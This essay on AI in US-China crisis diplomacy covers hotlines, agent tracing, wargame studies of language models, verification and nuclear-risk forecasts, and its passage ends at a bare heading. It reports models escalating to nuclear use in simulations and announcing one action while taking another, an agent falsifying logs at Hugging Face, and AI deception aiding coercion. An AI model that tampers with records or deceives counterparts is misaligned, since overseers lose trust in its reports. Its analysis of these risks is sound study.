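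Chris McGuire, who worked on the American National Security Council, is the most doubtful about going further. He thinks the modest results of the September summit may be near the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. He still sees value in talks that help each side understand the risks and build some confidence. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November either, but thought a modest agreement could be built on later. They differ mainly on whether a next step will follow. The 1963 hotline gives Sisson some support, since the 1972 agreement and the missile treaties came after it, but the later history of the hotlines with China supports McGuire.

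### Lines that survive, and agents that can be traced

Existing crisis lines might not work in a war, because nobody designed them to survive an attack or its side effects, such as the loss of satellites, power or undersea cables. Proposed improvements include a dedicated channel for faster messages, an agreement by both sides to strengthen their equipment, and a promise not to attack the systems that carry the line. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has proposed CATALINK, a network of simple devices that would send short messages between leaders without using the internet. The designs would be open, so that each government could check the devices for hidden functions.

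How much better hotline hardware would help depends on whether the other side answers. Suppose a line has a 60 per cent chance of surviving the start of a war and the other side answers half the time, so that a call gets through 30 per cent of the time. Three independent lines would raise the chance that at least one survives to 94 per cent, and the chance of a completed call to 47 per cent. Persuading the other side to answer 90 per cent of the time would raise the chance of a completed call to 54 per cent with a single line, and to 84 per cent with three. In peacetime the equipment nearly always works, so almost all the gain comes from getting calls answered, which diplomats have to arrange. Better hardware therefore seems useful for the worst cases, but it seems unlikely to make up for the lack of an agreement about when to answer.

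Tracing agents is a more promising technical problem. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) discusses identifiers that would show which system an agent is and who is responsible for it, along with real-time monitoring and records of the agent's actions. An identifier would work rather like the signals in the 1972 agreement, letting the other side recognise who is approaching and whom to ask. It would help only with accidents, since an attacker would leave it off or copy someone else's. The falsified logs at Hugging Face show that a misbehaving agent might also tamper with the records, so they would have to be kept where the agent could not reach them.

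B could also investigate for itself. In the power-grid example, suppose B has AI tools that examine the intrusion and correctly tell an accident from an attack 80 per cent of the time. If they indicate an accident, the chance of an attack falls from 30 per cent to about 10, and B holds back. B then retaliates by mistake after only 20 per cent of accidents, compared with 55 per cent when A had a hotline but learned of only half of its accidents. Nobody knows whether investigators could reach 80 per cent accuracy within an hour, because people often take weeks to trace an intrusion and an attacker would try to make its work look accidental. But unlike most of the technical tools considered so far, this one would help even without the other government's cooperation.

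### Language models in simulated crises

Governments could also use AI to advise leaders during a crisis. A language model can translate a message, search old agreements or list possible explanations for an alarm faster than human staff. Researchers have mostly studied the more worrying possibility that it recommends escalating too far.

The best-known early experiment is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each simulation, one model ran all eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the countries could send messages and choose from a list of actions ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training) in three scenarios: a quiet start, an invasion and a cyberattack.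 They scored each action by how much it escalated the conflict.

All five models escalated, and the countries tended to build up their forces against each other even in the scenario with a quiet start. In that scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose about two and a half times over the two weeks. Nuclear strikes were rare. The version of GPT-4 without safety training was the most extreme, and one of its explanations for using nuclear weapons was "We have it! Let's use it." These models are now very old, so their scores are mainly useful as a starting point.

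Kenneth Payne of King's College London used much more capable models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. In each turn a player assessed the situation, predicted what its rival would do, announced its intentions and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were much rarer. No model surrendered or fully gave way, however badly it was losing, although some temporarily reduced the violence. When one side used a nuclear weapon, the other backed down only about a fifth of the time.

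In 86 per cent of Payne's games, an action went further than the player had intended, which is the sort of event that a hotline call should explain. But the players could already send each other messages, and they had learned to doubt them because both sides sometimes announced one thing and did another. Deadlines also affected GPT-5.2, which was restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply when it knew that time was running out. An adviser that seems cautious in a test without a deadline might therefore behave differently when a leader is short of time in a crisis.

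The advice also varies by model and by the country being advised. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on hundreds of scenarios written by experts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o gave less escalatory answers than models such as Qwen2 and Llama 3.1. Many of the models also recommended more restraint when advising China or Russia than when advising the United States or Britain. If both governments in a crisis consulted the same system, they might get different advice only because of what the model had learned about each country.

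Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that the models' tendency to escalate is easier to fix than it looks. They repeated a recent wargame experiment with two simple changes that needed no technical skill, and the models escalated much less. They conclude that restricting such uses would be premature. A careful foreign ministry could benefit from changes like these, but an official who wanted a harder line could probably get one with an equally small change, and the leader reading the advice might never know.

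### From simulated leaders to real ones

Payne's 95 per cent figure comes from simulated leaders and is not an estimate of what presidents would do. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, despite several serious crises, and Pauly (2018) found that the American officials and experts who took part in past wargames were mostly reluctant to use one. A simulated leader loses nothing when a city is destroyed. Its options include nuclear strikes, the scenario is written as a contest, and the model was trained on writing about war that focuses on crises that went wrong. Rivera and colleagues suggested that this training material might explain some of the escalation.

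Comparisons with people support the same caution. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how more than 100 national security experts and language models responded to the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The overall pattern of choices was similar, but individual actions differed considerably. The models' simulated discussions were also oddly harmonious. Telling the models that a player was a pacifist rather than an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference, so they can't be relied on to predict how a particular leader would behave.

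Such experiments can show which way an adviser built on a given model would lean, and what makes it lean further. Estimating the effect on a real crisis also requires knowing how often leaders follow the advice. Suppose a leader would escalate 10 per cent of the time without help, and the model recommends escalation 60 per cent of the time. The leader follows the recommendation one time in four and otherwise decides as they would have alone. The chance of escalation is then 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 60 = 22.5 per cent. If both sides use such advisers, the chance that at least one escalates rises from 19 to 40 per cent.

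Now suppose the model is excellent and recommends escalation only 2 per cent of the time. The leader's chance of escalating falls from 10 to 8 per cent. Because leaders in this example are already fairly cautious, a bad adviser can raise the risk much more than a good one can lower it, at least if all it offers is a recommendation. This is an argument for using AI to find out what happened, as in the power-grid example, and leaving the choice of response to people. The two roles overlap somewhat, since an AI analyst that wrongly reports an attack has in effect recommended retaliation.

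Nobody has measured how often a head of government would follow a machine's advice in a nuclear crisis, and doing so would be very difficult. Smaller questions are easier to answer. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war, and that governments should develop them "before paying a terrible price". American and Chinese officials could work together through a scenario in which an AI agent from one country breaks into a hospital network in the other. They would soon find out whether the company behind the agent reports the break-in, who phones the other government, and whether anybody answers.

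## Whether governments would use the tools in time

That exercise would need only a room and two governments willing to send people. Most of the technical tools described so far would need more before they could affect a leader's decision. Researchers have to build a version that works outside the laboratory, officials have to trust it, and an agency has to buy it and clear it for secret material. If both sides must use the tool, the rival has to accept it too. A head of government then has to consult it when time is short.

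### Where the path is likely to break

Building a prototype is the smallest obstacle to using AI mediators and advisers, because a language model and some written instructions are enough to start with. Trust is harder to obtain because it normally comes from a record of success, and serious crises are too rare to provide one. If a tool gave badly wrong advice in one crisis out of 20, its users would have to observe it in about 45 crises to have a 90 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

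Secrecy makes this worse, because governments rarely publish the mistakes of their classified systems. If ten governments each used the tool in nine crises, there would be a 99 per cent chance that at least one of them saw a failure, but each would have only a 37 per cent chance of seeing one itself. Most of the ten would therefore go on thinking that the tool was sound.

Governments also need time to buy the software and train staff to use it. The American State Department has spent two years introducing its staff to generative AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work*. It has trained about 55,000 people, and its internal system, StateChat, has grown from an experiment into a tool used across the department. Many employees still need to learn when to doubt its answers. Two years is quick for such a large organisation, but StateChat handles one government's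 own paperwork and doesn't need another government's consent. A system for secret negotiations would need stricter checks, and its developer might replace the underlying model before the checks were finished.

Governments are least likely to use the tools in time when doing so requires a rival's consent. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Bessent, speaking to CNBC, said AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and called those models "dangerous". The US government would be very unlikely to let a Chinese program propose terms for a treaty. The Chinese government, which suspected a backdoor in an Nvidia chip, would be just as wary of an American program.

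Publishing the code would help with simple programs. A program that scores every possible package of concessions needs no language model, so each government could read it line by line and run its own copy. Publishing a language model would help much less, because nobody can yet tell from its weights which side it favours. If consent is the main difficulty, governments may therefore be more likely to use a simple scoring program than a language model that mediates.

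A leader with an hour to decide is also unlikely to use an unfamiliar program. The tools most likely to matter in a crisis are those that staff already use in routine talks, just as the two navies' rules at sea worked because the navies met every year.

An invented example shows how much the weakest step matters. Suppose a joint tool has an 80 per cent chance of working as a prototype, then a 50 per cent chance of winning officials' trust, 70 per cent of getting through procurement, 20 per cent of winning the rival's consent and 50 per cent of being available when a leader needs it. Its chance of passing every step is 2.8 per cent. Making the prototype certain to work would raise that to 3.5 per cent, while raising the chance of consent from 20 to 40 per cent would raise it to 5.6 per cent.

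### What governments already use

Foreign ministries mostly use AI to prepare their own side. Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, built an assistant from open-source software. It turns transcripts, speeches and other material into a searchable database, according to Mint's *Singapore’s top diplomat has been talking about the uses of AI*. He said he does not dare switch it off, but also that "you cannot delegate accountability".

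Balakrishnan published the design. In *AI is changing national security bureaucracy*, Mohan thinks such tools could help small states most. He suggests that a delegation of five with its own AI systems might match the analysis and drafting of a mission of 50. That would be useful in the smaller conflicts that can draw in great powers, where one party often has far fewer experts than the other. Mohan also warns that AI can seriously misread history or present circumstances, and that officials will be tempted to let it make their decisions.

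Russia seems to use AI in a similar way. In November 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, President Putin's special envoy, described asking an AI system what a diplomatic agreement might look like, and then how to make it reflect Russia's position better. APN's *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию* (2026), a Russian news report, leaves open whether he meant a Russian system, because he had earlier described conversations about Russia with Grok, an American one. An envoy who prepared with a foreign company's model might reveal his side's worries to that company before the talks began.

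The clearest public example of such tools in peace talks dates from late 2020, when the United Nations used a platform called Remesh in Libya to collect and analyse the views of thousands of citizens. It worked on basic mobile phones and in local dialects, so it reached people whom an ordinary consultation would probably have missed. Mediators used it to learn what Libyans wanted, but it did no bargaining. Mint's columnist thinks no serious diplomat, Balakrishnan included, would rely on an AI system to negotiate an end to the war in Ukraine.

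Armed forces are moving faster. Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of war, announced plans on 30 September 2026 for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries can, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgement in American military AI, and Congress had passed neither by late November. The planned command would be a ready buyer for tools that promise speed in battle, but it is hard to name an office in Washington or Beijing that would buy tools for reaching agreement with the other side.

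### When bargaining skill serves coercion

Governments might also adopt such tools for the wrong reasons. Dafoe and colleagues accept that many abilities useful for cooperation are also useful for coercion. Understanding what another party wants reveals where it is weak. An agent that learns to make others believe its honest messages has learnt much of what it needs to deceive them. A device that makes promises credible also makes threats credible. Cooperation within a group can also hurt outsiders, as when sellers agree to fix prices. Two great powers could use better bargaining tools to settle a dispute in a way that harms a third country.

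Recent evidence makes the worry about deception more serious. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Diplomats, unlike most donors, expect the other side to manipulate them, so the advantage would probably shrink in negotiations. It might shrink less if a government used the system to persuade its rival's public or legislators.

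Better deception could undo what a good mediator achieves. In the earlier example, a weak B fooled the mediator's sources 20 per cent of the time, and mediation still cut the chance of war from 40 to 8 per cent. If an AI system helped a weak B stage better evidence, A would still believe reports that B was strong as long as the sources were fooled less than about 36 per cent of the time. Beyond that point, A would ignore such reports and always make the low offer, and the chance of war would return to 40 per cent. The same would happen if A merely suspected that a weak B could fool the sources that often.

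Dafoe and colleagues reply that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill should do more good than harm. They argue that the people who cooperate benefit by definition, while harm to outsiders is a side effect and will often be smaller. They also argue that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when both sides make them, as when two chess players both take lessons, whereas gains in cooperative skill add up. Finally, they argue that larger cooperative groups, from organisms to states, seem to have done better through history than smaller parasitic ones.

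The argument that coercive gains cancel out is the most important one between rival states, but it fits a race poorly. It depends on both sides improving at about the same time, and in a race one side may be well ahead. Even a temporary lead in deception could push the sources past the 36 per cent mark. Dafoe and colleagues call for research into when the argument holds, and say it is strongest where coercion only transfers wealth and destroys nothing.

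A better reply, which they also suggest, is to favour tools that are hard to use alone. They mention trusted mediators, hardware that can verify observations, and joint commitments such as contracts. A funder could test a tool by asking what a government would gain from having it while its rival did not.

| Tool | If one state has it | If both have it |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion or bluffing aid | A larger share, until the rival stops believing anything | Most gains cancel, but the mistrust remains |
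| Negotiation coach | A larger share, sometimes with a higher risk of war | Better-prepared talks, effect on war unclear |
| Programs that read each other | Nothing | Conditional promises |
| Sealed computer for inspections | Nothing | Checks that expose fewer secrets |
| Analysis of network intrusions | Fewer mistaken reprisals | Fewer mistaken reprisals by either |

By this test, the tools that are safest from abuse need the rival's consent, so governments are least likely to adopt them. Governments can adopt other tools alone, and already do, but these include the easiest to abuse. Intrusion analysis is the best compromise in the table, although a team that can reconstruct a break-in has also learnt a good deal about how to carry one out.

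### How much time is left

A tool for preventing war has little value if it arrives after one side's lead has made a settlement impossible. The deadline comes before the breakthrough. In the earlier example, A faced a rival that was about to become stronger, and benefits worth 1,000 were still to come. A would accept a settlement only if at least 475 of those benefits arrived before the rival's new system did. If they arrive at 100 a year, the two states need an agreement nearly five years before the new system arrives.

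Nobody knows when such a shift might happen. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect AI systems smarter than the smartest people in the 2020s or 2030s. The institute has strong views about urgency because it thinks such systems would probably lead to human extinction, and many forecasters expect a longer wait. Even within the institute's range, governments could need very different plans depending on when the systems arrive.

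If the shift is equally likely at any time from the start of 2027 to the end of 2039, an instrument that takes three years to come into use would have a 77 per cent chance of being ready before the shift, and a 38 per cent chance of being ready at least five years before it. An instrument that takes eight years would have a 38 per cent chance of being ready before the shift, and no chance of being ready five years ahead.

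Some agreements have come into force within three years, while others have taken much longer.

| Agreement | Talks began | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow–Washington hotline | 1962 | 1963 | Under a year |
| New START | 2009 | 2011 | Under 2 years |
| SALT I | 1969 | 1972 | About 3 years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1965 | 1970 | About 5 years |
| INF treaty | 1981 | 1988 | About 6½ years |
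| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | 1997 | About 17 years |

The treaties that were negotiated quickly mostly had something to build on. New START, for example, followed an earlier treaty with inspections of the same weapons. The INF talks broke off for more than a year after the Soviet side walked out in 1983, and succeeded only under a new Soviet leader. An AI treaty would have few predecessors, and the technology would change during the negotiations, so the treaties in the middle of the table seem a better guide to how long it would take than the quickest ones at the top.

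Research can take even longer. Tennenholtz published the idea of program equilibrium in 2004, and 22 years later it remains a topic for theorists. The mediator that Hörner and colleagues described in 2015 was not tested in a laboratory until 2020, when it did no better than direct talks. Software for one government's own use can spread in about two years, as StateChat did. The timescale for monitoring hardware that both sides trust is somewhere in between, and depends on new chips replacing old ones. AI systems may speed up the research, but they would probably speed up the race too.

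Governments and researchers can save years by working on a verification tool and the treaty that needs it at the same time. If each takes four years, doing one after the other takes eight and, on the assumption above, has a 38 per cent chance of finishing before the shift. Doing both at once takes four years and has a 69 per cent chance. Barnett and Scher argue for preparing an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development, before any government has the political will to use it. Their questions include how governments could monitor the computing power they know about, and how controls on specialised chips could support a long moratorium.

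The INF treaty offers some evidence against building verification tools early. The scanner that inspectors used at the Soviet missile factory went into operation in 1990, nearly two years after the treaty came into force. Once the leaders had agreed, engineers had a clear task and a deadline. But the scanner used X-rays, which physicists had understood for 90 years. The technology for tamper-resistant records of AI training is not as well understood, so an agreement that waited for it might come too late. The agenda is also evidence of demand only among people who already favour a halt, and governments have yet to ask for most of what it lists.

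### What the leaders will allow

Diplomacy also has to work in time, and it can move faster than laboratory research when leaders want a result. Both presidents approved the AI incident channel within a week of the American proposal. But Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks at which Bessent made the proposal had left out chip export controls. Leaving them out made agreement easier but postponed the hardest subject.

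The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November covers Chinese companies that rent computing power in other countries. Suppliers now need an American licence to send controlled chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will give a company based in China more than a set amount of computing power. The limit, which National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives in the rule's own units, is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a leading model of 2023. In the earlier treaty example, a cluster of that size would have taken about ten years to reach the forbidden amount of training. The rule therefore restricts far more than the few giant projects that a safety agreement would cover. It also adds licence requirements for some chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

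The rule was due to take effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The Commerce Department announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, interprets this as a sign of disagreement between American agencies. Bessent runs both the Treasury and the AI talks, so Beijing receives the offer of a warning line and the tighter chip limits from the same official. He told CNBC that keeping people in charge of military decisions had nothing to do with the competition. Chinese negotiators turned the 2024 talks in Geneva to export controls, and they may well do so again.

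The rule requires suppliers to keep records of how foreign data centres check who their customers are and who owns them. This could help a future treaty, because inspectors would need much the same information to find out who is using a large cluster. But the records will belong to American companies and their customers, and China has good reason to see them as a tool of the blockade. An agreement could reuse the method, though probably not the records.

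Trump has also set limits on what any talks may produce. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reported. After the September summit he had rejected any "brakes" on development and said a country in the lead does not "open it up" to the other side, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If he means that, he will not allow inspections of American data centres while he is president.

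Yet after the Shenzhen meeting he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. These positions are consistent if he objects mainly to international bodies. In that case, a global inspectorate would have almost no chance, but the two governments might agree on a shared set of tests that each runs on its own companies' models. Such tests would also fit Bessent's plan to compare testing methods.

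Xi speaks more warmly about restraint. He told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Business Today's *Trump Xi meet* contrasts this emphasis with Washington's interest in staying ahead. But a country that is behind gains more than the leader if both slow down, so Xi's words alone are weak evidence of what he would accept if China took the lead.

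The AI dialogue also depends on the rest of the US-China relationship. It was part of a September settlement that also included tariff cuts. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the two governments extended their trade truce by only two months beyond 10 November. If the truce collapses in January 2027, the AI talks may stop too. The comment period on the chip rule closes on 19 January, so the trade and chip disputes could both reach a critical point that month.

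Research is less affected when governments stop talking. Theorems remain valid, and laboratories can keep testing inspection methods. But software built around a particular AI model soon becomes outdated, and working relationships between officials fade quickly once the people who formed them move on.

### What each approach receives

Few figures allow a fair comparison of spending. The Cooperative AI Foundation, the main charity devoted specifically to cooperative AI, began in 2021 with a gift of $15 million. The International Atomic Energy Agency spends roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget on nuclear verification. The State Department has trained about 55,000 people to use AI, and if each earned $100,000, their pay would total $5.5 billion a year. Spread over five years, the foundation's gift comes to $3 million a year, less than a thousandth of that payroll.

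That ratio exaggerates how neglected the technical work is, because very few American diplomats deal with an AI race. If 50 officials worked on it full time, their salaries would cost $5 million a year, about the same as the narrow field's budget. The gap of more than a thousandfold between cooperative AI and all of diplomacy might therefore almost vanish if a funder counted only the diplomacy that deals with an AI race.

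The broad field has more sources of money, since chip companies and defence ministries already fund secure hardware for their own reasons. Their work does not fully meet a treaty's needs, because a company wants to protect its chips from thieves and has little reason to let a foreign inspector read them. Barnett and Scher list about 400 open questions about governing advanced AI and expect to make progress on only a small part of them.

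## How to estimate and compare the effects

Budgets show how much attention an approach already gets, but a funder also has to estimate what more money would change. Multiplying three numbers gives a rough answer:

share of risk removed = share of the risk that runs through the failure a tool addresses × reduction in that part if governments use the tool × increase in uptake that the extra effort brings.

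The comparison below assumes the same extra effort for each approach. All the inputs are made up, since nobody has measured them.

| | Share of risk | Reduction if used | Increase in uptake | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation software | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15% |
| More reliable hotlines | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.75% |
| Verification research that makes a treaty likelier | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2% |

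The figures for mediation software start from a guess that 30 per cent of the risk comes from states failing to find a settlement. The software removes a tenth of that share where governments use it, and the extra money makes them 5 percentage points more likely to use it.

An estimate has to count only the increase in uptake that an intervention causes. Foreign ministries already use AI to draft and search, so a donor who paid for one more assistant would change little, however good it was. An intervention can also make war more likely, for example if an AI negotiation coach persuades one side to risk a low offer.

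### How far the ranking depends on the inputs

To match the hotlines, the money would have to raise the uptake of mediation software by 25 percentage points instead of 5, since 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.75 per cent. That is unlikely because a rival would have to consent. Better software could also match them, but only if it removed half of the risk from failed settlements instead of a tenth. Even if every possible war came from a failure to find a settlement, the software would remove only 0.5 per cent of the risk, which is still less than the hotlines would.

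The estimate for verification research depends most on whether leaders want a treaty. A treaty also needs inspections good enough to satisfy them. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that leaders are willing, and research raises the chance of good enough inspections from 30 to 70 per cent. The chance of a treaty then rises from 7.5 to 17.5 per cent, the increase of 0.1 shown in the table. If the chance of willing leaders is only 5 per cent, the same research raises the chance of a treaty by 2 percentage points and removes 0.4 per cent of the risk, about half as much as the hotlines. Verification research removes more risk than the hotlines only if the chance of willing leaders is above about 9 per cent. After President Trump's remarks on AI regulation, a reasonable person could put that chance above or below 9 per cent.

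Any of these inputs could be wrong by a factor of three. If each has a 90 per cent chance of being within that factor, and the errors are independent, the product has a 90 per cent chance of being within a factor of about seven. The hotline figure could therefore be anywhere from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Hotlines would still have about an 84 per cent chance of being better than mediation software, so the fivefold gap in the estimates is a fairly good but not conclusive reason to prefer them.

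### Effects that cannot be added

In the example, a treaty that was certain to be in force would remove 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 per cent of the risk, and verification research removes 2 per cent. The treaty needs both good inspections and willing leaders to work, so these figures do not show that it is worth ten times as much as the research. If the research and the diplomacy each get credit for everything that would be lost without them, each gets the full 20 per cent, and the total is twice what the treaty achieves.

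The same problem affects smaller efforts. Suppose that extra diplomacy would raise the chance of willing leaders from 25 to 50 per cent.

| | Leaders willing | Inspections good enough | Chance of a treaty | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra effort | 25% | 30% | 7.5% | |
| Research only | 25% | 70% | 17.5% | 2% |
| Diplomacy only | 50% | 30% | 15% | 1.5% |
| Both | 50% | 70% | 35% | 5.5% |

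The research and the diplomacy together remove 5.5 per cent, which is 2 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and those 2 points can't be credited to either one alone. A funder doesn't have to divide the credit, but it has to guess what others will do, because the research removes 2 per cent if the diplomacy stays as it is and 4 per cent if the diplomacy is succeeding anyway.

Adding up the separate effects of tools that do the same job overstates their combined effect. If a hotline and AI analysis of network intrusions would each prevent half of all mistaken reprisals, and their failures are independent, together they would prevent three quarters of them, not all.

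### What nuclear experts expect from six policies

The closest thing to real inputs comes from research on nuclear war. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. The median estimate of the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045 was 5 per cent among the experts and 1 per cent among the superforecasters.

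Experts and superforecasters then estimated how six policies would change that risk. The median expert thought all six together would halve it, and the median superforecaster thought they would cut it by 42 per cent. The policy with the largest effect on its own was a crisis communications network, a secure system linking the leaders of every nuclear-armed state. The median expert expected it to cut the risk by 25 per cent and the median superforecaster by 15 per cent. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 10 to 51 per cent.

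Participants also estimated how likely governments were to adopt each policy, and how far that would change if a non-profit group received $500 million to promote it. For the network, the experts' median rose from 15 to 25 per cent and the superforecasters' from 10 to 18. The survey therefore covers every part of the formula, because its estimates of risk reduction already combine the share of risk with the reduction if used. Multiplying the median reduction by the median rise in adoption gives these results:

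| Policy | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 25% × 10 points = 2.5% | 15% × 8 points = 1.2% |
| "Failsafe" reviews, in which each state looks for ways its own systems could cause an accidental launch | 20% × 15 points = 3% | 10% × 3 points = 0.3% |
| AI risk assessment | 20% × 10 points = 2% | 7% × 3 points = 0.2% |
| Ending the American president's sole authority to launch | 10% × 10 points = 1% | 3% × 1 point = 0.03% |
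| Ratifying the nuclear test ban | 10% × 3.5 points = 0.35% | 5% × 2 points = 0.1% |
| Treaty against producing bomb material | 9% × 1.5 points = 0.14% | 3% × 4 points = 0.12% |

On the experts' figures, failsafe reviews do slightly better than the network, but on the superforecasters' figures the network does four times as well as the reviews. Both groups rate the two global treaties low. The experts thought that even $500 million would add only a few percentage points to the chance of adoption, while the superforecasters expected neither treaty to cut the risk by more than 5 per cent.

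These products are rough, because multiplying medians does not give the median of the products. A 25 per cent cut in a 5 per cent risk would be 1.25 percentage points, but when Williams and colleagues calculated the cut for each expert separately, the median was 0.85 percentage points. They also warn against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness. The survey counts a war that kills 10 million people the same as one that kills a billion, and the largest wars may account for much of a policy's value.

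The answers also show some overlap between policies. The experts' separate estimates for the six policies add up to a 94 per cent reduction in risk. If the policies worked independently, together they would cut the risk by about 65 per cent, but the median expert estimated 50 per cent. The superforecasters' separate estimates add up to 43 per cent, almost exactly what they expected from the whole package.

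### Why the survey may overstate the effect

A forecast of the risk in a world with a crisis network can reflect more than the network's effect. Nuclear-armed states would be more likely to build a network if they were already getting on better, so the risk could be lower in futures with one even if it did nothing. Similarly, many states that joined the NPT might have gone without nuclear weapons anyway. Participants may have allowed for the state of relations between nuclear-armed states, but nobody can tell how well.

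The sample was also unbalanced. Most of the experts worked in the United States or Western Europe, few had worked in government, and very few came from East Asia, so we can learn little from the survey about whether Chinese officials would answer a hotline. Sceptical participants pointed out that some states had failed to use their existing hotlines. Experts with more years in the field also expected less from the policies.

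Smaller groups answered questions on particular rivalries. Ten experts considered regular high-level dialogue between the United States and China. Their median estimates were that it would cut risk by 25 per cent and had a 45 per cent chance of adoption, rising to 55 per cent with funding. Twenty-five considered a new arms control agreement between the United States and Russia similar to New START. They expected a 20 per cent cut in risk and a 20 per cent chance of adoption, rising to 25 per cent with funding. Multiplying the cut in risk by the increase in the chance of adoption, as before, suggests that funding the dialogue would remove 2.5 per cent of the risk and funding the treaty 1 per cent. This comparison is weak because only ten experts assessed the dialogue. The median participant in the survey also thought that summits between rival countries would make no difference to the risk,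 so the experts who favoured dialogue must have had something more regular in mind.

### How widely forecasters disagree

Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025), in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, asked more specific questions. They work with the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and in 2024 they held workshops on possible conflicts with North Korea, Russia and China. Thirty-six experts took part in all. Every scenario began with 25 deaths in 2029. Participants estimated the chance that the crisis would climb from there through five thresholds:

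- 100 more deaths;
- an alert of the adversary's nuclear forces;
- the adversary's use of a nuclear weapon in the region;
- American use of one;
- a nuclear attack on an American state.

In one China scenario, participants' estimates of the chance of reaching the last threshold, all-out nuclear war, differed by 20 orders of magnitude. If the crisis happened once a second, one participant's figures implied such a war after 11 seconds on average, and another's implied a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. Disagreements about each step multiply. Someone who gives each of five steps a 10 per cent chance gets a final risk of one in 100,000, while someone who gives each step a 1 per cent chance gets one in 10 billion. Estimates varied as much within the groups of nuclear specialists and professional forecasters as between them.

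Disagreement about how likely war is matters less for comparing tools than for deciding how much to worry, because the formula uses shares of the risk. Two people whose estimates of the danger differ a thousandfold can still agree that hotlines would remove more of it than mediation software. Kwong and colleagues use a similar measure, the return on risk reduction investment, which is the percentage fall in the chance of all-out nuclear war when the probability of one step falls by 1 per cent. If a crisis had to pass through every threshold, the measure would be 1 for every step. Because crises can skip thresholds, it equals the share of the risk that passes through that step, which is the first number in the formula.

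The three workshops ranked the steps in a fairly similar order, with those after the first use of nuclear weapons near the top. But participants struggled to name measures that would affect those steps. They mostly recommended what they would have recommended anyway, including hotlines, which came up at every workshop. There was a more practical opportunity early in the crisis. The estimates implied that when an adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, there was a 40 to 45 per cent chance that fewer than 100 people had died. A hotline would still be useful at that stage, provided the other side answered.

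*U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Hu, Kamel and Story, 2025) uses expert forecasts to estimate the chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and China by 2030. The estimate is 1.3 per cent overall, 3.4 per cent if the United States stations nuclear weapons in the Indo-Pacific, and 1.1 per cent if it does not. A binding promise not to deploy them would therefore seem to cut the risk by 0.2 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. The true effect is probably smaller, because Washington would mostly deploy the weapons in crises that were already dangerous.

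The model is also very simple. The forecasters gave a 38 per cent chance of American nuclear deployments and a 2 per cent chance of a nuclear exchange if China took control of Taiwan. The second figure follows from the first if only deployment affects the risk of an exchange, since 0.38 × 3.4 + 0.62 × 1.1 ≈ 2. A war over Taiwan without deployments would then be no more likely to turn nuclear than peace, which is hard to believe. The model also leaves out simultaneous crises. A funder who used it for the first number in the formula would miss most of what a hotline could do during a war.

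### How little research tests the tools

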